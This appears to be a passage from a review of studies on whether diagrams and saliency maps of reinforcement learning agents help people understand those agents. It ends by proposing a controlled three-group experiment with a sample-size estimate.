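Participants also attributed human-like thoughts to the robots. In the interviews, someone said that the agent wanted to reach the exit "as safely as possible", although its reward had nothing to do with safety. One participant in the larger study thought the cleaning robot had divided the room into four quadrants. Hilpert and colleagues recorded such inferences without testing whether they were correct, so the study doesn't measure how often people are wrong. But it shows how readily people see a plan in a learning agent, and a box labelled "finds the microwave" could encourage the same habit.

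None of these experiments used a node-link diagram of a policy network. Neither Harley nor Ao and colleagues tested their diagrams on readers, so we have no direct measurement of what people learn from this kind of diagram.

### Pictures as a source of hypotheses

The best argument for pictures is that they give people ideas to test. Atrey and colleagues recommend saliency maps for exploration, and Geirhos and colleagues say the same of feature visualisations. On this view, a picture can be useful even if most of the ideas it prompts are wrong, as long as they take little effort to test.

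Pictures of agents have already helped people make observations specific enough to check. A sparse diagram made it easy to see that a Pong agent was relying on its opponent's position, and the reward bars in Anderson and colleagues' study exposed a fault in the agent's expectations. McInroe and colleagues could also see that their agent that received full images was failing when the object lay in a random place. Its plot collapsed to a single point, which meant that its network responded the same way to every situation.

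Vaguer observations need rewriting before anyone can test them. Atrey and colleagues suggest a template that states what the picture highlights, what the agent has supposedly learned, and what behaviour should result. For the microwave diagram, it might read, "These eight units are active in both sub-tasks, so the agent has learned where the microwave is and will go to it wherever we put it." Someone can then test the prediction by moving the microwave.

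To show that people can learn about sub-skills from the diagram itself, researchers would need a different kind of study. Participants could look at a diagram and predict which sub-tasks the agent will do worse at when a highlighted group of units is disabled. The researchers would then disable those units and score the predictions. The questions should include sub-tasks that the units should not affect, because otherwise someone who always predicts failure would get a high score. The researchers should also choose the agents and groups of units at random instead of picking the clearest examples.

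The result would be much easier to interpret with three groups. One would see videos of the agent with the real diagram, another would see only the videos, and a third would see the videos with a diagram made from an untrained network. If the first group does no better than the second, the diagram adds nothing to watching the videos. The study should also record confidence with every answer, because if the third group is as confident as the first but less accurate, people can't tell a meaningful diagram from a meaningless one.

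Such a study would need to be larger than most of those above. Detecting a difference between 60% and 70% correct takes about 350 independent answers per group, for an 80% chance of success at the usual 5% significance level. If each person answers 20 questions, each group needs at least 18 people, and more in practice, because answers from the same person aren't independent.
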